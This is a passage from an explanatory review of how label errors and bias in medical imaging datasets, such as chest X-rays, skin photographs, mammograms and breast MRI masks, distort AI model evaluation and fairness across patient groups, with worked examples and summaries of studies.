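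The rankings also changed. The model that ranked first for atelectasis against the report labels ranked ninth against the image labels, and the model that ranked first for consolidation against the image labels ranked thirteenth against the report labels. For fluid around the lung, which is easier to recognise without a history, the rankings were almost identical. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because several models had similar scores and there were only about 150 positive cases each of atelectasis and consolidation. But the two sets of report labels produced very similar rankings, which suggests that the source of the labels also mattered.

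Labels can also differ between sections of the same report. In 735 further cases from MIMIC-CXR, the researchers separately labelled the findings, which describe what the radiologist saw, and the impression, which gives the conclusion. Agreement between the two sets of labels was low, with an average kappa of 0.31.

Fytas and colleagues don't recommend one reference for every purpose. Image labels are better for testing whether a model detects what is visible, and report labels are better for testing whether it reaches the conclusion a doctor would reach with the patient's history. Neither shows for certain whether the patient had the disease.

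### What "matches the experts" means

When experts supply the reference standard, a model's score measures how often it agrees with them. Suppose two radiologists are each right for 90% of patients and make independent errors on a yes-or-no question. They agree with each other on 82% of cases. A model that is right for 95% of patients agrees with each radiologist on 86%. If the first radiologist is the reference, the model therefore scores higher than the second radiologist, and in this case it is also more accurate.

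But a model that copies the first radiologist perfectly, mistakes included, would score 100% on the same test while being right only 90% of the time. Testing both models against the second radiologist would lower the copy's score to 82%, while the better model would still score 86%. A developer who claims that a model matches or beats experts should therefore test it against experts who did not label its training data.

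Even that isn't enough if all the experts miss the same disease, as can happen with dental X-rays.

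## Whose data is labelled less accurately?

Label errors often affect some groups of patients more than others. Software may misread one group's reports, or clinicians may find disease harder to recognise in that group. A label can also measure something other than the patient's illness, or record patients as healthy because nobody tested them. More expert time can correct most of the software's mistakes and some of the clinicians', but it does little to fix a badly chosen label or a missing test.

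### Errors by labelling software

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that developers had checked the overall accuracy of the programs that label X-rays from reports, but not whether accuracy differed between groups of patients.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) ran such a check in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. They took 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the CheXpert labeller had marked "No Finding", with about 200 from each combination of sex and ethnicity (White, Black or other). A radiologist read the text of each report without seeing the X-ray. Only 64.1% of the reports described no finding.

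The label's accuracy did not differ significantly between men and women or between ethnic groups. But with 200 reports per combination, the check could easily have missed a difference of up to about nine percentage points between any two combinations. Age made a clear difference, with the label least reliable for patients over 80 and most reliable for those aged 18 to 40.

The software's "No Finding" label could be wrong more often for older patients even if the software labels their reports as accurately as younger patients', because fewer older patients have normal X-rays. Suppose it gives the label to 90% of normal reports and 15% of abnormal ones, whatever the patient's age. The label will be right 90% of the time for younger patients if 60% of their reports are normal, but only 45% of the time for older patients if 12% of theirs are. In MIMIC-CXR, the software gave the label to 63% of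 X-rays in the youngest group and 23% in the oldest, so an effect of this kind is likely. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that older patients often have several diseases at once, which makes their reports harder for both software and radiologists to label.

Petersen and colleagues cite this result as an example of mainly random label noise. The check can't show that the noise was mainly random, because it covered only "No Finding" labels, so every error it found was a missed abnormality.

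A radiologist who reads the report can correct most of these errors, and a good language model can now do much of the same work cheaply. The developer still needs to check a sample from each age group, because a program with the same error rates at every age can produce labels whose quality varies widely from one group to another.

Doctors' diagnoses can also be less accurate for some groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that doctors underdiagnose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease, more often in Black patients than in non-Hispanic white patients. Labels taken from those doctors' records would repeat the error.

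### Errors by clinicians

Skin disease is a useful test of whether clinicians' accuracy depends on the patient, because pigment can change how a rash or growth looks. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors to make diagnoses from photographs. The 364 photographs covered 46 diseases, most of them inflammatory, and were spread almost evenly across skin tones. Doctors could give up to three diagnoses for each image.

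The main results come from the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors who passed an attention check and diagnosed at least ten images:

| | Dermatologists | Primary-care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 27% | 14% |
| Difference on dark skin | 5 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Any of three diagnoses correct | 38% | 19% |
| Difference on dark skin | 3 points lower (not significant) | 4 points lower |

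The gaps were much larger for some diseases than these averages suggest. Dermatologists' first diagnosis was less accurate on dark skin by 20 percentage points for Lyme disease, 19 for pityriasis rosea (a common rash that is not dangerous), 18 for atopic dermatitis (eczema) and 10 for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer that can look like a rash). For lichen planus, an itchy inflammatory disease, dermatologists were if anything more accurate on dark skin.

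Experience seemed to matter for primary-care doctors. Those who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, counting an answer as correct if any of their three diagnoses was right. Groh and colleagues found no significant link between patient mix and this gap among dermatologists.

The low overall accuracy is partly due to the study's design. Doctors had only a photograph and didn't know which diseases might appear, whereas annotators in a labelling project would normally get a list. The reference standard is also uncertain, because it depended on checks by three dermatologists. If they too made more mistakes on dark skin, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

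A biopsy gives a reference diagnosis that depends less on how the skin looks. Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, describe an early version of Diverse Dermatology Images, a public collection of images of biopsied lesions. They searched ten years of Stanford records for lesions on dark skin and matched each with a lesion on light skin, if possible with the same diagnosis and from a patient of the same sex and similar age. The 440 images included 207 of dark skin, 48 of them malignant, and 208 of light skin, 49 of them malignant. The later version has 656 images, according to *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022).

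Matching matters because a difference in the mix of diseases can easily be mistaken for an effect of skin tone. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) found only a small effect of skin tone in AI models tested on this collection, and raises the question of whether the mix of diseases matters more. Few studies allow such a comparison. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of research on examining skin through a magnifying instrument, found that studies rarely report sensitivity and specificity by skin type.

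Even the skin-tone groups depend on judgement. Both teams used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* points out that doctors designed this scale to classify sensitivity to sunlight rather than skin colour. Some patients may therefore be in the wrong group, which would usually make a real difference between groups look smaller.

### Would more readers help?

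In the photograph experiment, the dermatologists' most common first diagnosis was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for a single dermatologist. But for 23% of the images, no dermatologist listed the correct disease, so no vote could have found it. Groh and colleagues don't report these figures separately for light and dark skin.

If readers share a blind spot for one group, adding readers can even widen the gap in label quality. Suppose the readers from the earlier voting example, each right for 85% of patients, make independent mistakes in group A but all get the same 10% of patients wrong in group B. A majority vote then gives these results:

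| Number of readers | Labels correct in group A | Labels correct in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 0 points |
| 3 | 94% | 89% | 5 points |
| 5 | 97% | 90% | 7 points |

A project in this position would do better to find a reader who has often seen the disease in group B, or to get biopsies for some of those patients, than to hire more readers with the same training.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

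Radiologists commonly grade knee osteoarthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. The grade describes visible damage to the joint. Doctors also use it to help decide who gets a knee replacement, although it only loosely matches patients' pain.

Slides published by the US National Academies summarise an experiment that compared this grade with patients' own reports of pain. The researchers used X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Black patients reported severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for all patients. Stress or other causes outside the knee may have made their pain worse, or their knees may have had damage that the radiologists' grade did not capture.

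To test this, the researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's pain score from the X-ray alone. They applied it to 1,295 other patients and measured how much of the pain gap between groups remained after adjusting for the radiologists' grade or the network's prediction. The gaps below are in points on a 100-point pain scale.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain | After adjusting for radiologists' grade | After adjusting for network's prediction |
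|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap, while the network's prediction accounted for 43%. This suggests that the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the grade leaves out, and that Black patients have more of it.

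The network might instead have used a shortcut. A team led by Dartmouth Health trained networks on the same collection of X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the predictions were surprisingly accurate. Knee X-rays don't show what people avoid eating or drinking, so the networks must have used other patterns in the images. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed between clinical centres, so a network could appear to predict an outcome by recognising where an X-ray came from.

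The pain researchers checked for such problems. Their network still predicted pain better than the grade did within racial and income groups, and they found no sign that it relied on a feature of one particular site. These checks make it less likely that a shortcut explains the whole result, but the researchers couldn't identify which features of the knee the network used. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, so neither is a good guide to an individual patient's pain.

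Hiring more radiologists would make the grades more consistent, but even an average of ten grades would miss anything the scale doesn't measure. A model meant to identify painful knees needs pain reports from patients. According to the National Academies slides, these reports are much harder to find alongside X-rays than radiologists' readings, which every hospital stores. Pain reports would be a poor label for some other purposes, such as measuring joint space width.

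Even a perfectly recorded label can also be the wrong one to use. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a study of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health-care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

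But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because access to care is unequal. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, costs $7,000. If the programme accepts patients with predicted costs above $9,000, it will accept only the first. The second would have to become much sicker to qualify.

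Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in the real algorithm. At the same risk score, Black patients had more signs of uncontrolled illness than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The costs were accurate, so no panel of doctors could have fixed these labels by checking them. If experts had spent a few hours before the project began asking whether cost was a fair measure of need, that would have helped more than thousands of hours of checking afterwards.

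### Patients who were never tested

Developers often take labels from laboratory results in hospital records, because paying clinicians to review every patient's notes would cost too much. A patient with a positive test gets a positive label, and everyone else, including patients who were never tested, gets a negative one. Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, use such labels.

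*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) distinguishes unequal overall testing rates from undertesting, in which doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. Only undertesting that misses disease makes the labels worse. If doctors skip the test only for people who don't have the disease, all the negative labels are correct.

Labels can also be less accurate for one group even when doctors test both groups at the same rate. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of them with an infection, and doctors test 300 patients in each group. They test 80 of the infected patients in the first group but only 60 in the second, perhaps because they are less familiar with the second group's symptoms. Even if the test is perfect, the labels miss 20 infections in the first group and 40 in the second. The infection also appears to be a quarter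 less common in the second group.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens then examined admissions to a Boston hospital recorded in MIMIC-IV, a widely used public collection of patient records. Black patients were less likely than white patients to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) did so more carefully in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, which compared emergency visits at the same Boston hospital and one in Michigan. Where possible, they matched each visit by a Black patient with one by a white patient with the same age, sex, main complaint and urgency score. Matching reduced the gap in blood count testing in Boston from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7.

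| Test | Boston: white patients | Boston: Black patients | Gap in Boston | Gap in Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel (blood chemistry) | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin (heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

Most of the original gap therefore reflected differences between the patients, and for troponin, Black patients had more tests. For three other tests, the researchers found no significant difference that held at both hospitals. The urgency score could itself be biased, but leaving it out of the matching gave similar results.

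The remaining gaps are small, but proportionally larger for a rare test. The gap of 0.9 percentage points in blood cultures means that Black patients had about 8% fewer of them. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as the others, Black patients' records would also contain about 8% fewer positive labels. The study can't show whether they do, because nobody knows what the missing tests would have found. Some of the extra tests on white patients may have been unnecessary.

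The pattern was different again among patients whom doctors had already recognised as very ill. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) studied who was tested for lactate, which helps doctors recognise septic shock, among 15,601 intensive-care patients with sepsis at the Boston hospital. Black patients' odds of having a test on the first day were 1.19 times those of white patients, and the researchers found no significant difference for Asian or Hispanic patients or for those with limited English. Women were as likely as men to have the first test but had about 6% fewer measurements during their stay. These results don't show whether people who never reached intensive care were undertested.

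In the photograph experiment, Groh and colleagues also asked doctors whether they would refer each patient for a biopsy. Dermatologists would have referred patients with dark skin less often than those with light skin when the disease was cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, and more often when it was eczema, which isn't life-threatening. If they did the same in a clinic, a collection of biopsied lesions would include too few of these lymphomas on dark skin, even if every biopsy result were correct.

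Adding more readers doesn't help when a patient was never tested, because there is no result to read. A developer can leave untested patients out, but a model trained only on tested patients may not work for anyone else. Recording the untested patients' labels as unknown and then testing some of them at random is more honest. In the invented example, the second group has 700 untested patients, 40 of whom are infected. Testing 200 of them would find about 11 infections on average. That would show that the "healthy" labels are unreliable, and roughly how unreliable, but about 29 infected patients would remain among the other 500.

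## How do unequal label errors change a model's performance across patient groups?

When one group's labels contain more errors than another's, the errors can make a model look unfair when it performs equally well for both groups, or hide its poor performance in one. The outcome depends mainly on whether the errors are random or systematic, and on whether the test labels contain the same errors.

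### False gaps and hidden gaps

Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer for 90% of patients in each of two groups. The test labels are right for 98% of patients in group A and 88% in group B, and the errors are random. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its apparent accuracy is:

- group A: 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 88.4%
- group B: 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 80.4%

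The gap of 8 percentage points comes entirely from the test labels. A developer who blamed the model might collect more training data from group B, but even a perfect model would score 98% in group A and 88% in group B. Random label errors can also hide a real gap. If the model were right for only 82% of group A, its apparent accuracy there would be about 81%, almost the same as in group B.

Some performance gaps between patient groups are not caused by label errors, and better labels would not close them. Petersen and colleagues point out that a task can be harder in one group because the data contain less information. For example, breast tissue partly covers the lungs on a frontal chest X-ray, which may explain why models in one study recognised some diseases less well in women even when the researchers trained them only on women.

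Systematic errors, which a model learns, can create a real gap and also hide it. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of them with pneumonia. The labels are correct in group A, but in group B doctors have missed the 30 smallest pneumonias. One model has learned to call such cases healthy in group B, while another finds every pneumonia. The test labels contain the same omissions as the training labels, so in group B the two models score as follows:

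| | Real sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that repeats the doctors' omissions | 70% | 100% | 0 |
| Model that finds every pneumonia | 100% | 100% | 30 |

Both models score perfectly in group A. The first therefore appears to treat the groups equally, although it misses 30% of the disease in group B. The second appears to overdiagnose patients there.

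### Can the model tell the groups apart?

The first model could only fail group B alone because it could recognise who belonged to that group. *Subgroup separability* is how well a model can do this from the data. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain its effect with a basic rule of probability. For two groups, the chance of a positive label given an image is:

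(chance the patient is in A × positive rate for such images in A) + (chance the patient is in B × positive rate for such images in B)

Take a type of X-ray on which 60% of patients in both groups have pneumonia. If doctors miss a quarter of the pneumonias in group B, only 45% of that group's X-rays have a positive label. A model with a decision threshold of 50% would learn one of these answers:

| | Group A | Group B |
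|---|---|---|
| Model recognises the group | 60%, "pneumonia" | 45%, "no pneumonia" |
| Model can't recognise it; groups are equally large | 52.5%, "pneumonia" | 52.5%, "pneumonia" |
| Model can't recognise it; 80% of patients are in B | 48%, "no pneumonia" | 48%, "no pneumonia" |

In the second row, group A's correct labels keep the model's performance from falling for group B. In the third row, group B's wrong labels reduce performance for both groups, and a comparison between them would find no difference.

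In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) measured separability by training models to predict a patient's group from an image. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the model did no better than guessing.

| Groups | Type of image | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Retinal photograph | 0.64 |
| Men and women | Skin image | 0.72 |
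| Under 60, and 60 or over | Skin image or retinal photograph | 0.80–0.81 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Skin image | 0.89 |
| Under 60, and 60 or over | Chest X-ray | 0.92–0.93 |
| White and non-white | Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.95 |
| Men and women | Chest X-ray | 0.98–0.99 |

Doctors' impressions are a poor guide to these figures. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had three experienced radiologists judge patients' race from 480 chest X-rays, and they did only slightly better than chance. The internal features of a model not trained to recognise race identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

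Jones and colleagues relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. The affected group was women, patients aged 60 or over, patients with darker skin or non-white patients, depending on the comparison. For each of 11 combinations of data set and attribute, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on the original labels.

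Where separability was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed. The exception was the comparison by sex in MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy also fell significantly for men, whose labels were correct. Jones and colleagues suspect that the model learned a separate rule for each sex and so had fewer examples from which to learn each rule.

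The results fit the theory, but they don't isolate separability as the cause. All six combinations above 0.9 came from two large chest X-ray collections, and all five below came from skin or retinal images. The retinal collection was also the smallest, which makes a real loss harder to detect. A cleaner test would keep the images the same and change only how recognisable the groups are.

### Breast density and the choice of threshold

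*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a test. It used about 192,000 mammograms graded for breast density from A (mostly fatty) to D (densest). The model only had to separate A and B ("not dense") from C and D ("dense").

The researchers grouped the images by scanner manufacturer rather than by type of patient. Hologic scanners had produced 89% of the images, GE 8% and Fujifilm 3%. A network could identify the manufacturer perfectly (AUC 1.00). For comparison, the researchers divided the images at random into three equal groups, which no network could tell apart.

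In each experiment, they changed the label from "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of the grade C patients in one group. They left grade D alone because a reader is unlikely to mistake the densest breasts for fatty ones. After training, they set the decision threshold so that 10% of the "not dense" images in a validation set (separate data used to choose a model's settings) would be false alarms. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels that had the same bias as the training set.

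When the changed labels belonged to one of the random groups, the model's sensitivity in all three groups stayed at about 0.91 if the threshold was set with correct labels, but fell to about 0.83 if it was set with biased labels. An audit that compared sensitivity between groups would have missed this loss.

The results for the scanner makers were very different. The table gives the model's sensitivity, measured against the correct test labels:

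| Changed labels | Threshold set on | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct labels | 0.923 | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| Fujifilm | Correct labels | 0.750 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| Fujifilm | Biased labels | 0.728 | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| GE | Correct labels | 0.941 | 0.780 | 0.914 |
| GE | Biased labels | 0.931 | 0.726 | 0.901 |
| Hologic | Correct labels | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.898 |
| Hologic | Biased labels | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.518 |

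When Hologic's labels were biased, the same trained model found 90% of dense breasts on Hologic images with one threshold and 52% with the other. The image counts explain the gap. After the change, about 21% of the Hologic images labeled "not dense" really showed dense breasts. If the model flagged 90% of those and 10% of the images that truly weren't dense, 27% of the images labeled "not dense" would count as false alarms. To lower that figure to 10%, the researchers' procedure raised the threshold until the model missed nearly half of the dense breasts. The real false alarm rate on Hologic images was then only 1.2%.

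Biased training labels therefore did little to harm the model's ability to rank Hologic images by density. Most of the harm came from the threshold, and a correctly labelled validation set would have prevented that harm.

The same remedy doesn't work for a small group that the model can recognise. When the labels for Fujifilm images were biased, sensitivity on those images was 0.750 even with correct validation labels, because the 10% target depended almost entirely on Hologic images. The model had learned to give Fujifilm images lower scores, and their false alarm rate also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%. A lower threshold for Fujifilm alone might recover much of the lost sensitivity, but the experiment used one threshold for all three makers.

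Stanley and colleagues tested only one rate of mislabelling in one direction, and they assumed that the original density labels were correct. Models can also tell scanner makers apart extremely easily, so the results may carry over best to groups that models recognise almost perfectly, such as men and women on chest X-rays, and less well to men and women on retinal photographs.

### Age and breast tumour masks

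MAMA-MIA is a public collection of breast MRI scans from 1,506 patients with cancer. Each scan has two masks of the tumour, one from a panel of 16 radiologists and one from an existing segmentation model. Researchers can therefore treat the radiologists' masks as correct and study the effect of using the model's masks instead.

In *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) first compared the machine masks with the radiologists' masks. The average Dice score was 0.81 for the youngest patients (about 40 and under) and 0.86 for the oldest (about 55 and over). The difference remained after they adjusted for which of the collection's four sources each scan came from. But age explained only about 1% of the variation in Dice scores, so it is a poor predictor of the quality of any one patient's mask.

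The same audit found that pooling the sources could hide gaps between ethnic groups. The researchers calculated the share of each group's masks that were among the best quarter of all masks. This share differed between the groups compared by 3 percentage points in the whole collection but by 10 points in one source. Asian patients made up only 6% of the collection, so some of the 10-point gap could be due to chance.

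In a second paper, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, the team trained new models on 349 patients from each of three age groups. The table gives average Dice scores against the radiologists' masks, except in the second row:

| Training and scoring | Youngest | Middle | Oldest | Gap, oldest minus youngest |
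|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on radiologists' masks | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Same model, scored against machine masks | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Some machine masks used for youngest | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Some machine masks used for oldest | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Equal numbers of easy and hard cases | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| Trained on machine masks | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

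The first two rows describe the same model. Scoring it against the machine masks made the age gap look 40% larger than it was, which the researchers call the "biased ruler" effect. In the pneumonia example, flawed labels hid a gap instead. Whether such labels exaggerate or hide a gap depends on whether the model makes the same errors as the test labels.

Training on the machine-drawn masks widened the real performance gap between younger and older patients by 66%. Average Dice scores fell in every age group, by 0.05 for the youngest patients and about half as much for the oldest. Projects that train one model on masks drawn by another could widen gaps in the same way.

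Parikh and colleagues tested whether a model's fairness depends on the quality of one group's labels by replacing the radiologists' masks with machine masks in one age group at a time. They concluded that this had no meaningful effect, which is a fair description of the result for the youngest patients. But swapping the oldest patients' masks widened the gap from 0.040 to 0.057, about as much as the biased ruler had inflated it. The gap widened because the oldest patients' scores improved, and worse labels are unlikely to explain an improvement.

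The test was also weak, because the new labels were not much worse than the old ones. The team swapped in the machine's outline only where two experts had rated it "good" and it already closely matched the radiologists' outline.

Chance may account for some of these changes. With 349 patients in a group and Dice scores that vary widely, each group average has a margin of error of roughly 0.02. Comparisons between rows are more precise because they use the same patients. But if a change of 0.017 after one swap is due to chance, a change of 0.026 after training on machine masks is not overwhelming evidence either. The biased ruler result is firmer because it involved no retraining.

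Some of the age gap probably doesn't come from the labels. It remained when the team trained and tested on radiologists' masks, with age groups of equal size and the same mix of easy and hard cases. Younger women tend to have denser breasts, which can obscure a tumour's edge. That would also make the radiologists' masks less reliable for younger patients, and the collection has no better reference to check them against.

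### Do chest X-ray models underdiagnose some groups?

The most prominent dispute over label bias concerns the large public chest X-ray datasets. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and all three combined. They measured how often a model predicted "no finding" for patients whose labels recorded a disease, and called this the underdiagnosis rate.

In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. CheXpert showed a similar pattern for age and sex, but in ChestX-ray14 men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, possibly because the oldest group was very small.

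Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. The researchers argued that general label noise would have increased both kinds of error, so the models must have been misclassifying these patients as healthy. They acknowledged that the labels came from clinical records and might already contain the same bias.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not support this conclusion. One of their objections was that disease is more common in some groups than in others. Among women in CheXpert, 7% of white patients over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% of Black patients under 40.

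Those percentages mean that the odds of "no finding" are about 3.5 times as high in the younger group before anyone examines the lungs. A model that can estimate age and race will lean towards "no finding" when a younger Black woman's X-ray is unclear. If the same threshold is used for everybody, the model will miss more disease in her group and raise fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this pattern, which can arise even if every label is correct.

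Their other main objection was that the test labels came from the same collections as the training labels. If doctors had underdiagnosed a group, a model that copied them would match the test labels and show no gap, while a fair model would disagree with the labels in that group and appear biased. The measured gaps can be read as underdiagnosis by the model only if the test labels are correct. But then the training labels are correct too, and the model can't have learned the bias from them.

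Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed to the noise in report-derived labels. In a separate letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) criticised how the study assessed bias.

Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the objections don't show the models were fair, and that patients may be harmed just as much whatever the cause. The cause still matters because it determines the remedy. If the gap comes from differences in age or in how common disease is, developers can reweight the training data or adjust the thresholds. If doctors labelled the same signs as disease in one group and as healthy in another, the most effective remedy is to relabel the images.

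Yang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by testing CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of disease labels, on images that radiologists had labelled directly. On 666 CheXpert images, the model was at least about as accurate as three other radiologists. But for the three findings the paper highlights, its sensitivity differed more between sexes, age groups and races than the radiologists' did.

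This makes it less likely that errors by report-reading software produced the gaps. They could still be an effect of using a single threshold, as Yang and colleagues also did. Radiologists supplied the reference standard too, so comparing the model with radiologists would not reveal a blind spot for one group that they all share. CheXzero also learned from radiologists' reports, so it isn't free of human labelling habits.

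Jones and Glocker argue in their primer that analyzing the data alone cannot settle such questions, because the same records can fit opposite explanations. A disease may appear less often in one group's records because it is rarer in that group or because doctors miss it more often there. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which explanation is more plausible, or obtain better labels for some of the patients.

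### Finding the wrong labels

One way to look for biased labels is to ask which training examples led the model to its mistakes. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, estimate how a model's error on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more:

influence = −(test gradient) × (inverse Hessian) × (training gradient)

A gradient measures how the error on one image changes as the model's internal settings change, and the Hessian describes how the error over the whole training set curves around the current settings. A high positive score means the training image makes the mistake worse, so its label is worth rechecking.

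The researchers first tested the method on handwritten digits, with 20% of the nines relabelled as fours. At a suitable cut-off, it flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones.

The method did much worse on CheXpert, where the researchers had changed 20% of the "present" labels for fluid around the lung to "absent". Wrong labels still tended to have higher scores, but many correct ones did too. For one misclassified X-ray examined closely, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. The researchers consider this better than chance, but the evidence is weak. If the training set had equal numbers of positive and negative images, a tenth of all its labels would be wrong, and ten images picked at random would include three or more with wrong labels about 7% of the time.

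To save computing time, Jørgensen and colleagues calculated the X-ray scores from only the last layer of the network, which may have weakened them. More fundamentally, the method starts from the model's mistakes on test images, so it needs test labels that don't share the bias. The experiments also didn't include patient groups; the wrong labels belonged to one digit or one diagnosis.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, propose an audit of masks that needs no correct labels. It works as follows:

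1. Divide the images into five parts, and predict the masks in each part with a model trained on the other four.
2. Flag every pixel where the model confidently disagrees with the recorded mask. "Confidently" means that its probability for an answer is at least as high as its average for pixels that have that answer as their label.
3. Divide the number of flagged pixels by the area that the recorded or predicted mask covers, and average the result for each group.
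4. Check whether the recorded masks are mostly too large or too small.

The main test used 30,000 photographs of faces. The researchers shrank some of the women's masks and left the men's unchanged. The audit's error rate for women was 3.1% when none of their masks were shrunk, 9.3% when a quarter were and 15.0% when half were. The rate for men stayed at about 3%. The audit also correctly indicated that the women's masks were too small.

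The signal weakened when all the women's masks were too small, because the models had learned to draw women's masks too small and their predictions no longer differed from the labels. The audit is therefore least reliable when all of a group's masks have the same error. It also can't distinguish bad labels from hard images. On a collection of skin lesion images with no artificial errors, the rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin, which could reflect careless outlines, lower contrast or both.

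### Correcting the model

A common approach is to remove information about the group from the model's internal features, so that it can't learn a separate rule for each group. Jones and Glocker prove that this can't succeed on a test set with the same biases as the training set, because a model that ignores the group loses accuracy on the recorded labels if the group helps to predict them. The approach might still help for patients whose correct diagnoses don't follow the biased pattern, but an ordinary test set can't show that benefit.

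If the task is harder in one group than in another, the easiest way to force a model to have equal error rates in both may be to make it worse for the other group. Petersen and colleagues regard this "levelling down" as especially undesirable in health care.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues give their model each patient's group during training. The groups share most of the network, but the model learns a small adjustment for each group's labelling style. When it draws a new mask, it uses the adjustment for the group with the better labels, whichever group the patient belongs to. The developer can choose this reference group, or the software can pick the one whose masks the model learns more easily.

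After the researchers shrank half of the women's masks, an ordinary model's overlap with the correct masks was 5.5 percentage points lower for women than for men. Their method reduced this gap to 0.5 points, while methods that removed group information or pushed the model towards equal error rates left it between 5.5 and 6.7 points. But the new method increased the gap measured against the biased masks from 11.5 to 12.0 points, so a developer with only those masks would have concluded that the correction had failed.

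In a smaller experiment with 8,000 training images, the researchers compared their method with two simpler ones:

| Training | Gap against correct masks | Gap against biased masks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.7 points | 11.9 points |
| Adjustment for labelling style | 6.4 points | 12.1 points |
| Men's images only | 1.3 points | 12.5 points |
| Ordinary, then a small set of correct masks | 0.5 points | 11.6 points |

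Both simpler methods did much better. The paper gives the size of the small correct set as 200 images in one place and 1,000 in another, but either is a small fraction of the 8,000. Training on men alone probably worked because the outlines of men's and women's faces are similar. It would be riskier for organs or diseases that look different in men and women.

The new method also depends on one group having mostly good labels. In another test, the researchers gave incorrect masks to 85% of the women and 65% of the men. The real gap was 8.9 points with ordinary training and still 7.0 with the correction. On microscope images of cells, where the two labelling styles differed only slightly, the correction reduced the gap from 4.4 points to 3.6.

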